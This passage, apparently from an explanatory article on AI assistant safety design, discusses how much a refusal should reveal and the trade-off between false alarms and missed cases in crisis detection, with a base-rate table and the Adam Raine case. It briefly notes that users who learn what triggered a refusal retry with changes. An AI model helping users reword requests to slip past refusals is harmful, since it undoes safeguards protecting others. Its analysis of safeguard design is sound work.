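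Exact reasons can also help people who mean harm. If the assistant names the word or quantity that triggered a refusal, they learn what to change, and most users in Kireyev's logs who stayed after a refusal tried again. The assistant can usually avoid this by naming the subject but not the trigger, for example by saying, truthfully, "I don't help with chemical weapons."

Even naming the subject of a refusal can give the user a clue. If an assistant answers nine questions about ordinary chemicals and then cites weapons when it refuses the tenth, it has confirmed which chemical matters. Refusing without an explanation is justified in such cases, as in OpenAI's pathogen example. The user still knows that the assistant has withheld something, and the company can publish the general rule.

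### The cost of false alarms

Crises are rare, so a system that catches most of them will also send messages to many people who are not in crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The table shows what would happen with two hypothetical detector settings. The strict setting catches 70% of people with these signs and wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else. The sensitive setting catches 95% and wrongly flags 2%.

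| Setting | People at risk who get a message | People at risk who are missed | Others who get a message | Share of messages that go to people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,050 | 450 | 1,997 | 34% |
| Sensitive | 1,425 | 75 | 19,970 | 7% |

The sensitive setting reaches 375 more people at risk and sends about 18,000 more unneeded messages, or 48 for each extra person reached. That number seems acceptable if the message is one line that users can skip. It would be far too many if the assistant ended the conversation or contacted the police. The company should therefore be more certain that a person needs an intervention when the intervention is stronger.

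A company can also become surer that a user is at risk by looking at more than one message, without making its detector more sensitive. OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's conversations. Only 23 scored above 90%, but the rise in flagged messages over four months was a far clearer sign than any single score. However, the company then has to keep track of what people confide over weeks or months, as OpenAI's safety summaries already do to a limited extent, and users need to know that such notes exist.
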